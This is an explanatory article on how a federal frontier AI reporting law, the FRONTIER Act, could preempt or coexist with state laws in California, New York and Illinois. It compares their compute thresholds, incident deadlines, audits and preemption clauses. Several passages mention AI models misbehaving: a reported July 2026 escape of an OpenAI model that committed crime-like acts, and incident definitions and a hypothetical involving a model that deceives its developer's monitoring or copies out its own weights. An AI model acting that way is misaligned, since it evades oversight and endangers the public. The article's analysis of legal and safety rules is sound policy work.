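# Federal preemption and state frontier AI laws: how a national compute reporting statute could displace, absorb or coexist with state duties

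## What is preemption, and why does an AI reporting law raise it?

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the US Constitution. The issue arises for AI because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models, while Congress is considering a federal law on the same subject. The state laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. A federal law could end those duties, leave them in force alongside its own, or protect some of them by name. The outcome would depend mostly on a few lines of the federal text.

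An incident in July 2026 shows how the question of preemption would arise. An OpenAI model escaped the constraints the company had set and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), did things that would amount to several white-collar crimes if a person had done them. Suppose a developer in this position were subject to both California's SB 53 and the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the same month. The bill counts loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" and would require the developer to report it to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. The Under Secretary, a new position, would also write the rules and license outside verifiers, according to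 the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and it sets its own deadline and definition of an incident.

If the federal law does not address state reporting duties, the developer very probably must still file with California. Sending two reports to two offices is tedious but possible, and federal and state duties ordinarily apply side by side unless something in the federal law displaces the state duty.

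### The Supremacy Clause and the routes of displacement

Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, whatever their own state's law provides. Lawyers call this sentence the Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer that Congress's research staff wrote for legislators, sets out the routes by which federal law displaces state law:

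- **Express preemption.** Congress writes the displacement into the statute. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors introduced it, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in listed subjects, incident reporting among them.
- **Field preemption.** Federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer that Congress left no room for the states. If Congress built a complete federal system of registration and incident reporting for frontier developers, a court might hold that no state could run a parallel register, even though the statute never mentioned state law.
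- **Conflict preemption.** Compliance with both laws is impossible, or the state law stands in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve. A state that published every incident report in full would collide with a federal law that promised developers confidentiality for the same reports.

Lawyers call field and conflict preemption "implied" because courts infer them from a statute's structure and purpose. An express preemption clause does not rule them out, so even when Congress writes a narrow clause, a court can hold that the statute displaces more state law than the clause names.

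The field preemption cases most obviously relevant to a reporting law concern immigration. Pennsylvania once required foreign nationals to register with the state, pay a fee and carry a state identity card. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the federal registration scheme displaced all these requirements. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court struck down a state law that made it a state crime to break the federal registration rule, even though the state duty matched the federal one. A developer could argue that a federal AI register should have the same effect.

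The argument is weakened by the fact that the Court in *Hines* relied heavily on the link between regulating foreigners and the national government's core responsibilities. A state's interest in knowing about accidents at a software company is much more ordinary. The Court has also refused to infer field preemption from detail alone, since Congress often writes intricate laws without meaning to exclude the states. Even in nuclear safety, where federal law does occupy the field, the Court in *English v. General Electric* (1990) let a whistleblower sue under state law because the suit had no "direct and substantial" effect on safety decisions at the plant. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, therefore makes an ambitious claim when it argues that a bill under which federal agencies help to develop voluntary best practices would let those agencies occupy the entire field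 of AI regulation, because voluntary guidance is less detailed than the schemes the Court has found insufficient.

Conflict preemption can apply even when a company has a way to avoid the conflict. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Supreme Court has found it impossible to comply with both federal and state law even where a company could have asked a federal agency for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product. A state therefore cannot always defend a conflicting law by arguing that the developer could withdraw its model from the state. Ordinarily, though, a developer that owes both a federal and a state report can comply by sending both.

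Every form of preemption requires a federal law that governs private parties, because Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. Many preemption clauses are worded like orders ("no State shall enact or enforce"), but the Supreme Court upholds them by reading them as giving a right to the regulated company. It read the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as giving airlines a right to operate free of state rules on fares and routes. An AI clause in the same style would give developers a federal right that they could raise as a defence if a state sued them for failing to report.

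Policy statements do not preempt state law. On March 20, 2026, the White House issued a legislative framework that urged Congress to replace the states' AI laws with a uniform federal approach. In *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis advised companies that the framework did not change the law and that they should prepare for continued overlap. An executive order of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the task force can win only on grounds found in existing law.

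### Ceiling, floor and savings clause

When Congress addresses state law in a statute, it can set a ceiling, which states may not exceed or add to, or a floor, a minimum that leaves more protective state rules in force. It can also add a savings clause, which names the state laws or powers that the statute leaves alone. Bills often label this clause a "rule of construction".

Suppose a federal statute includes this duty: "A frontier developer shall report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours." A state already requires a report within 24 hours. Whether the state rule survives depends on the next sentence of the federal statute.

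| Choice | The next sentence | The state's 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | "No State may enforce any requirement on incident reporting by frontier developers." | Falls |
| Floor | "A State may enforce any requirement on incident reporting that is more protective than this section." | Stands, if a court agrees that it is more protective |
| Ceiling with savings clause | "No State may enforce any requirement on incident reporting by frontier developers, but nothing in this section affects generally applicable consumer protection law." | Falls, though the state may still sue a developer that deceives its customers |

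Some federal ceilings displace more state law than others. Several federal statutes bar state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that this phrase preempted California's rules for slaughterhouses, even though the slaughterhouses could have obeyed both governments. In other cases the Court has let states keep requirements that match the federal ones in substance and add their own remedies, such as damages. Under a ceiling of this type, California could not require a 24-hour report, but it might well keep a 72-hour duty that copied the federal text. The ceiling in the table is stricter and would displace that duty too.

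A savings clause protects only the state laws its wording covers. According to a one-page guide to preemption from Duke University (2022), the clause's legal effect depends greatly on the specific words. In the last row of the table, the state keeps its deception law but loses its reporting rule because the clause mentions deception and not reporting.

Drafters can move between these options quickly. The FRONTIER Act began as a ceiling with savings clauses. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a new summary that made it a floor, so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later. She had not yet released the full text, and the summary is a poor guide to the clause's effect, which depends on exact wording.

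### How courts read an express clause

When a federal statute contains an express preemption clause, a court starts with the clause's wording. The Supreme Court calls the purpose of Congress the "ultimate touchstone" in preemption cases, but it looks for that purpose primarily in the text, and then in the structure and aims of the whole statute.

Small differences in wording have decided preemption cases. The Airline Deregulation Act displaces state laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court has treated "related to" as deliberately broad. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), it held that the phrase barred a state from enforcing guidelines on fare advertising, although the guidelines set no fares. The Federal Railroad Safety Act uses narrower wording, letting states regulate until a federal rule is "covering the subject matter". In *CSX Transportation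 v. Easterwood* (1993), a suit over a collision at a level crossing, the Court read "covering" to mean that the federal rule must substantially subsume the subject. The claim that the train was going too fast failed because federal rules set maximum speeds, but the claim about poor warning devices went ahead. A federal bar on state rules "related to" catastrophic risk might displace a state's protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, while a bar on state rules about subjects that federal rules "cover" would probably leave that protection alone until a federal rule dealt with it.

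When a federal statute can be read either to preempt state law or to leave it in place, the outcome may depend on whether the court applies the presumption against preemption. That presumption comes from *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947). Courts applying it assume that federal law does not override the states' historic police powers (their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare) unless that was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress".

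The Court still held that federal law preempted most of the state-law complaints in that case. They alleged that a grain warehouse had charged unfair prices, run unsafe elevators and mixed different qualities of grain. Congress had amended the federal Warehouse Act to make the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over federally licensed warehouses "exclusive", and the Court found this clear enough to overcome the presumption, even where the state's standard was stricter than the federal one. A complaint that the warehouse had not obtained state approval for certain construction contracts survived because the Act did not address that subject.

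It is disputed whether the presumption against preemption still applies to express preemption clauses. In the Supreme Court case *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), Puerto Rico had passed its own law to restructure the debts of its public utilities. The federal Bankruptcy Code bars states from passing such laws and sends insolvent municipalities to a federal procedure, Chapter 9. However, a 1984 amendment to the Code's definition of "State" had excluded Puerto Rico's municipalities from Chapter 9. Puerto Rico argued that the bar therefore could not bind it. The Court held that the amendment changed only who could use Chapter 9, so Puerto Rico was still a "State" for purposes of the bar. Because the statute had an express clause, the Court relied on its plain wording and applied no presumption. The decision left Puerto Rico with neither the federal procedure nor its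 own, which shows that a clear enough bar can remove a state rule even where federal law puts nothing in its place.

Lower courts have since disagreed about how far that reasoning goes. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2023 that the federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had dropped the presumption for express clauses, while the Third Circuit kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated. California is in the Ninth Circuit, so a federal court there would probably hear a suit over SB 53 without a presumption in the state's favour. The Service's list does not include the Second Circuit, which covers New York, or the Seventh, which covers Illinois.

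Even a court that keeps the presumption against preemption would have to decide whether a state AI law covers a subject that states have historically regulated. Incident reporting falls within one of the oldest state powers if the court treats it as public safety regulation, but has almost no history at any level of government if the court treats it as regulation of frontier model training. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Supreme Court declined to apply the presumption to maritime commerce because the federal presence there was long and significant. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it applied the presumption to drug labelling despite a century of federal regulation, explaining that the presumption depends on the historic presence of state law. A state defending an AI law would rely on *Wyeth* and could add that the federal government has no long record of regulating AI models.

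### Training compute: the trigger and the figure

Most frontier AI laws decide whom to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A common approximation for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens comes out at about 1.02 × 10^26, just over the line. If 100,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would last about a month.

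The threshold counts the total number of floating-point operations, so a slow cluster can reach it by running for long enough. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, describes the unit as floating-point operations "per second", but that measures a computer's speed. The FRONTIER Act also counts computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

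Legislators like compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is a rough proxy for danger, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, and a new model below the threshold may match an older one above it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The EU lets regulators designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. A House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would have the responsible Secretary set "capability or other thresholds" in place of a fixed number.

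The FRONTIER Act uses compute to decide who must report, but it does not require developers to report how many operations went into a model. Its transparency reports cover such things as a model's release date, intended uses and risk assessments, and its registration statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The omission of compute matters for preemption because the July text bars states from regulating certain subjects, including disclosures about a model's "training" that relate to catastrophic risk. A state could therefore have lost the power to demand the compute figure for purposes related to catastrophic risk, even though no federal office would have been collecting it.

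### Federal compute reporting since 2023

The federal government has asked companies for compute figures once, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover training activities, the security of model weights (the learned parameters) and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a speed, 10^20 operations per second, rather than a total number of operations.

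In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to turn this into a standing duty. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and answered the bureau's questions. The rule never became final, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. California's governor did not sign SB 53, the first of the state frontier laws, until September 2025, so it never overlapped with the federal duty and no court had to decide how the two fitted together. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in the state bills to the one in the order.

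The federal measures that replaced the order are largely voluntary. A June 2026 executive order created a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to models before release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Securities law, export controls and other general federal rules also impose disclosure duties, which may cover some events at an AI company. Congress has not enacted a general duty to report frontier AI incidents or training compute, and these rules do not substitute for one.

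The FRONTIER Act would change that, but it is still a bill. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel in early December. A Utah legislator on the panel had no confidence that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and a privacy advocate did not expect one in that time either. The industry's representative expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

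## What must frontier developers already report to the states?

The three state frontier laws take effect in stages. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028.

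The three texts share much of their wording. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53, often sentence by sentence. Illinois borrowed from both states, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains, but it alone requires developers to hire outside auditors.

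Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states and nationwide. This fairly describes the documents developers must publish, but it describes incident deadlines, audits and registration less accurately because the states still differ on them.

### Who has to comply

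All three laws apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Every such developer must publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

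The House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the compute threshold but defines "large" by both revenue and spending. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

These definitions cover different companies. A start-up that earned $80 million over three years and spent $2 billion on training would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. A software group with $2 billion in annual revenue that trained one frontier model and spent $300 million on AI over the same period would be large under the state laws but not under the federal bill. If the federal law displaced the state laws, the software group would no longer have to publish a framework.

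In California and New York, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under these statutes for failing to do so, because their penalty clauses apply only to large developers. The FRONTIER Act's penalties for failing to report apply to frontier developers of any size.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, sections 4 and 5 (July 2026 text) |
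|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 | Not enacted; framework, yearly audit and registration would start one year after enactment |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Same | Same | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
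| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Same | Same, with minimum contents set by the Under Secretary |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers, by the time of release; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries | All frontier developers; delay allowed for some confidential releases |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
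| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Same | Same | Always reportable |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Same as New York | Every three months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary agrees to |
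| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly | Yearly; very large developers also need a licensed verifier |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Disclosure statement and fee | Yearly disclosure statement and fee |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes | None in these sections |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incidents also go to the Attorney General | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
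| Confidentiality | Incident and internal-use reports exempt from public records law | Same | Same | Access to these reports only for staff who need it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Up to $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

### The published documents

A frontier AI framework explains how a developer deals with catastrophic risk. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without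 meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

All three states require the framework to cover the same ten topics. Among other things, a developer must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the risks of models it uses only internally. New York requires the developer to describe all this "in detail", words that California and Illinois leave out.

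All three laws require a developer to follow its own framework, but none sets a level of safety that a model must reach. A company that promises more in its framework therefore exposes itself to more liability. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the Under Secretary write minimum requirements for frameworks. Licensed verifiers would also judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

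The report on each new model is much simpler. It gives the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that already puts this information in a system card, the technical document that many developers publish with a new model, does not need to write a separate report for the states.

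The state laws are stricter than the federal bill on false statements. They prohibit a frontier developer from making any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, whether in a filing, a blog post or an interview. A developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The equivalent clause in section 4 of the FRONTIER Act covers only statements that the developer makes in the reports on new models and knows to be inaccurate or misleading.

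New York's requirements may also grow without new legislation. The New York State Senate text lets the new office write regulations and consider further reporting or publication duties, such as a duty to disclose what happened after an incident.

### Incidents and internal use

The state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
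- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same list but removes the injury condition from weight theft and loss of control. The federal bill would therefore require a report of an event like the OpenAI escape of July 2026 even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, an escape that injured nobody is reportable only if it fits another category, most plausibly the one on deception.

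In June 2026 the federal sponsors released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) noted that the draft's definition of an incident, unlike the states' definitions, did not require actual harm. The draft left out deception and used California's 15-day deadline. By July the sponsors had added deception and shortened the deadline to 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois.

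The reporting period also starts at different points. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois and New York, and under the federal bill, it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait for its investigation to finish.

Large developers must also send the states quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These cover models that may never be released, including those a company uses for its own research. A developer can switch to another reasonable timetable in California by informing the state in writing, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change.

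The public will see little of this material. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, and the receiving offices publish only anonymized totals. The offices may share incident reports with other parts of government. California requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security first, while New York lets its office decide whether to weigh them.

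### Audits, registration and whistleblowers

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

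New York and California both considered a similar requirement for outside evaluation but dropped it. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, but it met fierce opposition and does not appear in the signed text. California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. Both laws instead require large developers only to disclose how they use third parties.

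The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside review. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Very large developers would also retain a federally licensed independent verification organization to report at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass the audit and still receive a critical report from the verifier.

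In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills about the people and organizations that carry out such reviews. SB 813 concerns organizations that independently verify AI systems, and AB 1405 concerns AI auditors. SB 53 as enacted lets developers decide whether to hire such a reviewer.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement giving its names, addresses, owners and contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the past five years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The FRONTIER Act copies much of this, including the ownership rules, but requires yearly renewal and raises the penalty to $10,000 a day.

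California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that their developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send whoever reported the concern a monthly update on the investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois also requires an anonymous channel and clear notice of employees' rights, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

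### Example: stolen model weights

Suppose a large frontier developer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. The model operates in all three states, every law in the table is in force, and the federal law has not displaced any state duties. The developer's reporting duties depend on what else it knows that morning.

| What the developer knows | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
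|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are gone and nobody has been hurt | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report | Under Secretary, by 9 a.m. Thursday |
| Nobody has been hurt, but the theft poses an imminent risk of death | No incident report, on a literal reading | Same as California | Same as California | Law enforcement, by 9 a.m. Tuesday |
| The thieves have used the model in an attack that injured someone, and the danger has passed | Office of Emergency Services, by the Tuesday 15 days later | Department of Financial Services, by 9 a.m. Thursday | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, by 9 a.m. Thursday | Under Secretary, by 9 a.m. Thursday |

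In the first case, which is the most likely on the day the theft is discovered, no state receives an incident report. The theft of a frontier model could greatly affect public safety, but the state definitions do not cover it until someone is hurt.

The second case involves the states' 24-hour rule for emergencies. In all three states, the rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, but a theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it has resulted in death or injury. Read literally, the rule does not apply to a theft that is about to cause its first death, though a court might not accept that reading and a sensible developer would call the police anyway. Under the FRONTIER Act, the theft is an incident from the start, so the 24-hour deadline applies. The bill does not make entirely clear whether the developer must then also report to the Under Secretary within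 72 hours, so a careful company would make both reports.

If the injury happens later, the state deadlines start later. Suppose the developer learns on Monday of the following week that the thieves' attack has injured someone. It must report to New York and Illinois by that Thursday, ten days after it discovered the theft.

The states could learn the facts in a few other ways. If the model deceived the company's monitoring systems to copy out its own weights, the deception category might apply even without an injury. An employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the theft created a catastrophic danger could tell California's Attorney General, although the company itself did not have to. And if the developer had failed to follow the security practices in its own framework, the Attorney General could sue.

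### Can a developer obey all of these laws?

Complying with one of the four texts does not make it impossible to comply with another. A developer can write one framework detailed enough for New York, send every incident report within 72 hours, and have its auditor cover both the Illinois and the federal requirements. A report sent to California within 72 hours easily meets that state's 15-day limit. All three states also have clauses under which following a federal incident-reporting rule can count as compliance with their own.

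The FRONTIER Act comes closest to conflicting with the state laws on confidential releases. It would let a developer delay its public report on a model that it releases under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, provided that it sends the report to the Under Secretary. The state laws require a public report by the time the developer makes the model available to a third party. The developer could comply with both, because the Act would allow the delay without requiring it, and the states allow redactions for national security. But the developer could still argue that the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose.

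A confidentiality duty in a federal contract would conflict more sharply with state disclosure duties. SB 53 gives way wherever it "strictly conflicts" with what a developer has agreed in a contract with a federal body. The RAISE Act has no such exception, so in New York the developer would have to rely on redactions.

Developers therefore have a stronger complaint about the cost of keeping up with these differences than about any conflict between the laws.

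### Other states and enforcement so far

Several other states have considered similar laws. CSIS lists Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 among the bills still under discussion in mid-2026. The Michigan bill would require third-party audits, while the Massachusetts bill would make them optional. Virginia enacted SB 384, which directs a legislative commission to study independent verification organizations. Earlier versions would have set up a licensing system for them. Utah's HB 286 would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and protecting children. The White House opposed it in February 2026, and it did not become law.

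Little is public about enforcement. SB 53 is the only one of the three laws that applied during 2026, and its incident reports are confidential. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a private group has to persuade that office to act.

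California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, starting January 1, 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 1, 2029. New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements.

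## Which preemption clauses have been proposed, and what would their words do?

Federal proposals to displace state AI laws have become narrower since 2025. The earliest would have suspended almost every state rule on AI without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would displace state rules on three listed subjects and give developers federal duties on all three. Its effect is hard to predict because section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", but the bill does not define "new".

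### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have barred states and cities from enforcing certain AI laws for ten years. The ban covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as the Future of Privacy Forum quotes the text. States and cities could have kept laws that made AI easier to develop or use.

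The clause went far beyond frontier models because it also covered automated decision systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores loan applications. Portland, Oregon, would probably have had to stop enforcing its ban on the use of facial recognition by shops and other private businesses open to the public. Before the vote, House members exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* that a committee spokesperson said the change would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

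The Senate took up the bill under budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a budgetary effect. Senators therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. In principle, a state can refuse a grant and keep its law, so a funding condition is weaker than preemption. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that states would have had little real choice. It read the revised text as still containing a blanket ban and as putting the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at risk, not just the $500 million the bill added.

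Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. She then turned against it, arguing that Congress should not block state laws before passing federal protections for children's safety and privacy online. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

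### Executive action without a statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order directs federal officials and cannot by itself displace state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not override a state's rules on prisoners' appeals, even to carry out an international court's judgment. Order 14365 gave a Justice Department task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, but the task force needs grounds in existing law. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comment on a policy statement that federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Congress can authorize an agency to preempt state law by regulation, but a policy statement only gives the agency's opinion of existing law. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Supreme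 Court declined to defer to such an opinion, which the Food and Drug Administration had put in the preamble to a rule, that federal law preempted state lawsuits over drug labels. Courts have said little about the AI measures themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the Act in May 2026 before any court ruled. In late November, the outlet was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a ruling before Congress passed a statute.

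### The White House framework and Senator Blackburn's bill

The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026 asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to keep states out of areas "better suited to the Federal Government", according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). These phrases express political goals and would work badly as statutory text. A judge applying "undue" would have to weigh each state law's burdens against its benefits, and "better suited" does not identify any subject.

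The framework would have left states their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. It recommended relying on existing agencies and industry-led standards instead of creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI. That position is hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act, whose Under Secretary would write binding rules for frontier developers.

Blackburn's bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, combined preemption with the kinds of federal protection she had demanded in 2025. It included the Kids Online Safety Act, a duty of care for chatbot developers and a federal right over digital copies of a person's voice and likeness. It would have required the Department of Energy to test advanced systems for severe risks, to answer concerns that preemption would remove state AI safety laws. Lennett notes that the bill would have repealed Section 230, which shields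 online platforms from liability for what their users post.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes Section 121 as covering state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The section would have barred states from establishing, continuing in effect or enforcing such laws for three years, unless Congress renewed the ban. Generally applicable laws would have survived, as would rules on how companies distribute, offer or use AI systems after deployment.

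The draft thus depended on a distinction between developing a model and deploying it. A state law on how a company presents a chatbot to the public regulates deployment, but requiring the company to retrain the model so that it stops encouraging self-harm would regulate development, even if the underlying concern is the same. The Future of Privacy Forum expected disputes over this distinction because many state laws mix the two. *US Federal*, a note on the draft by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would remain unaffected, while the three state frontier laws might be preempted.

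The ban also went well beyond catastrophic risk. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said it would apply to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and some provisions of SB 942, on watermarking AI content.

The draft met opposition from several directions. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a June 16 letter that technology companies would use the provision in court against state measures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

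The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills so each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with a different preemption clause.

### The three subjects in section 9

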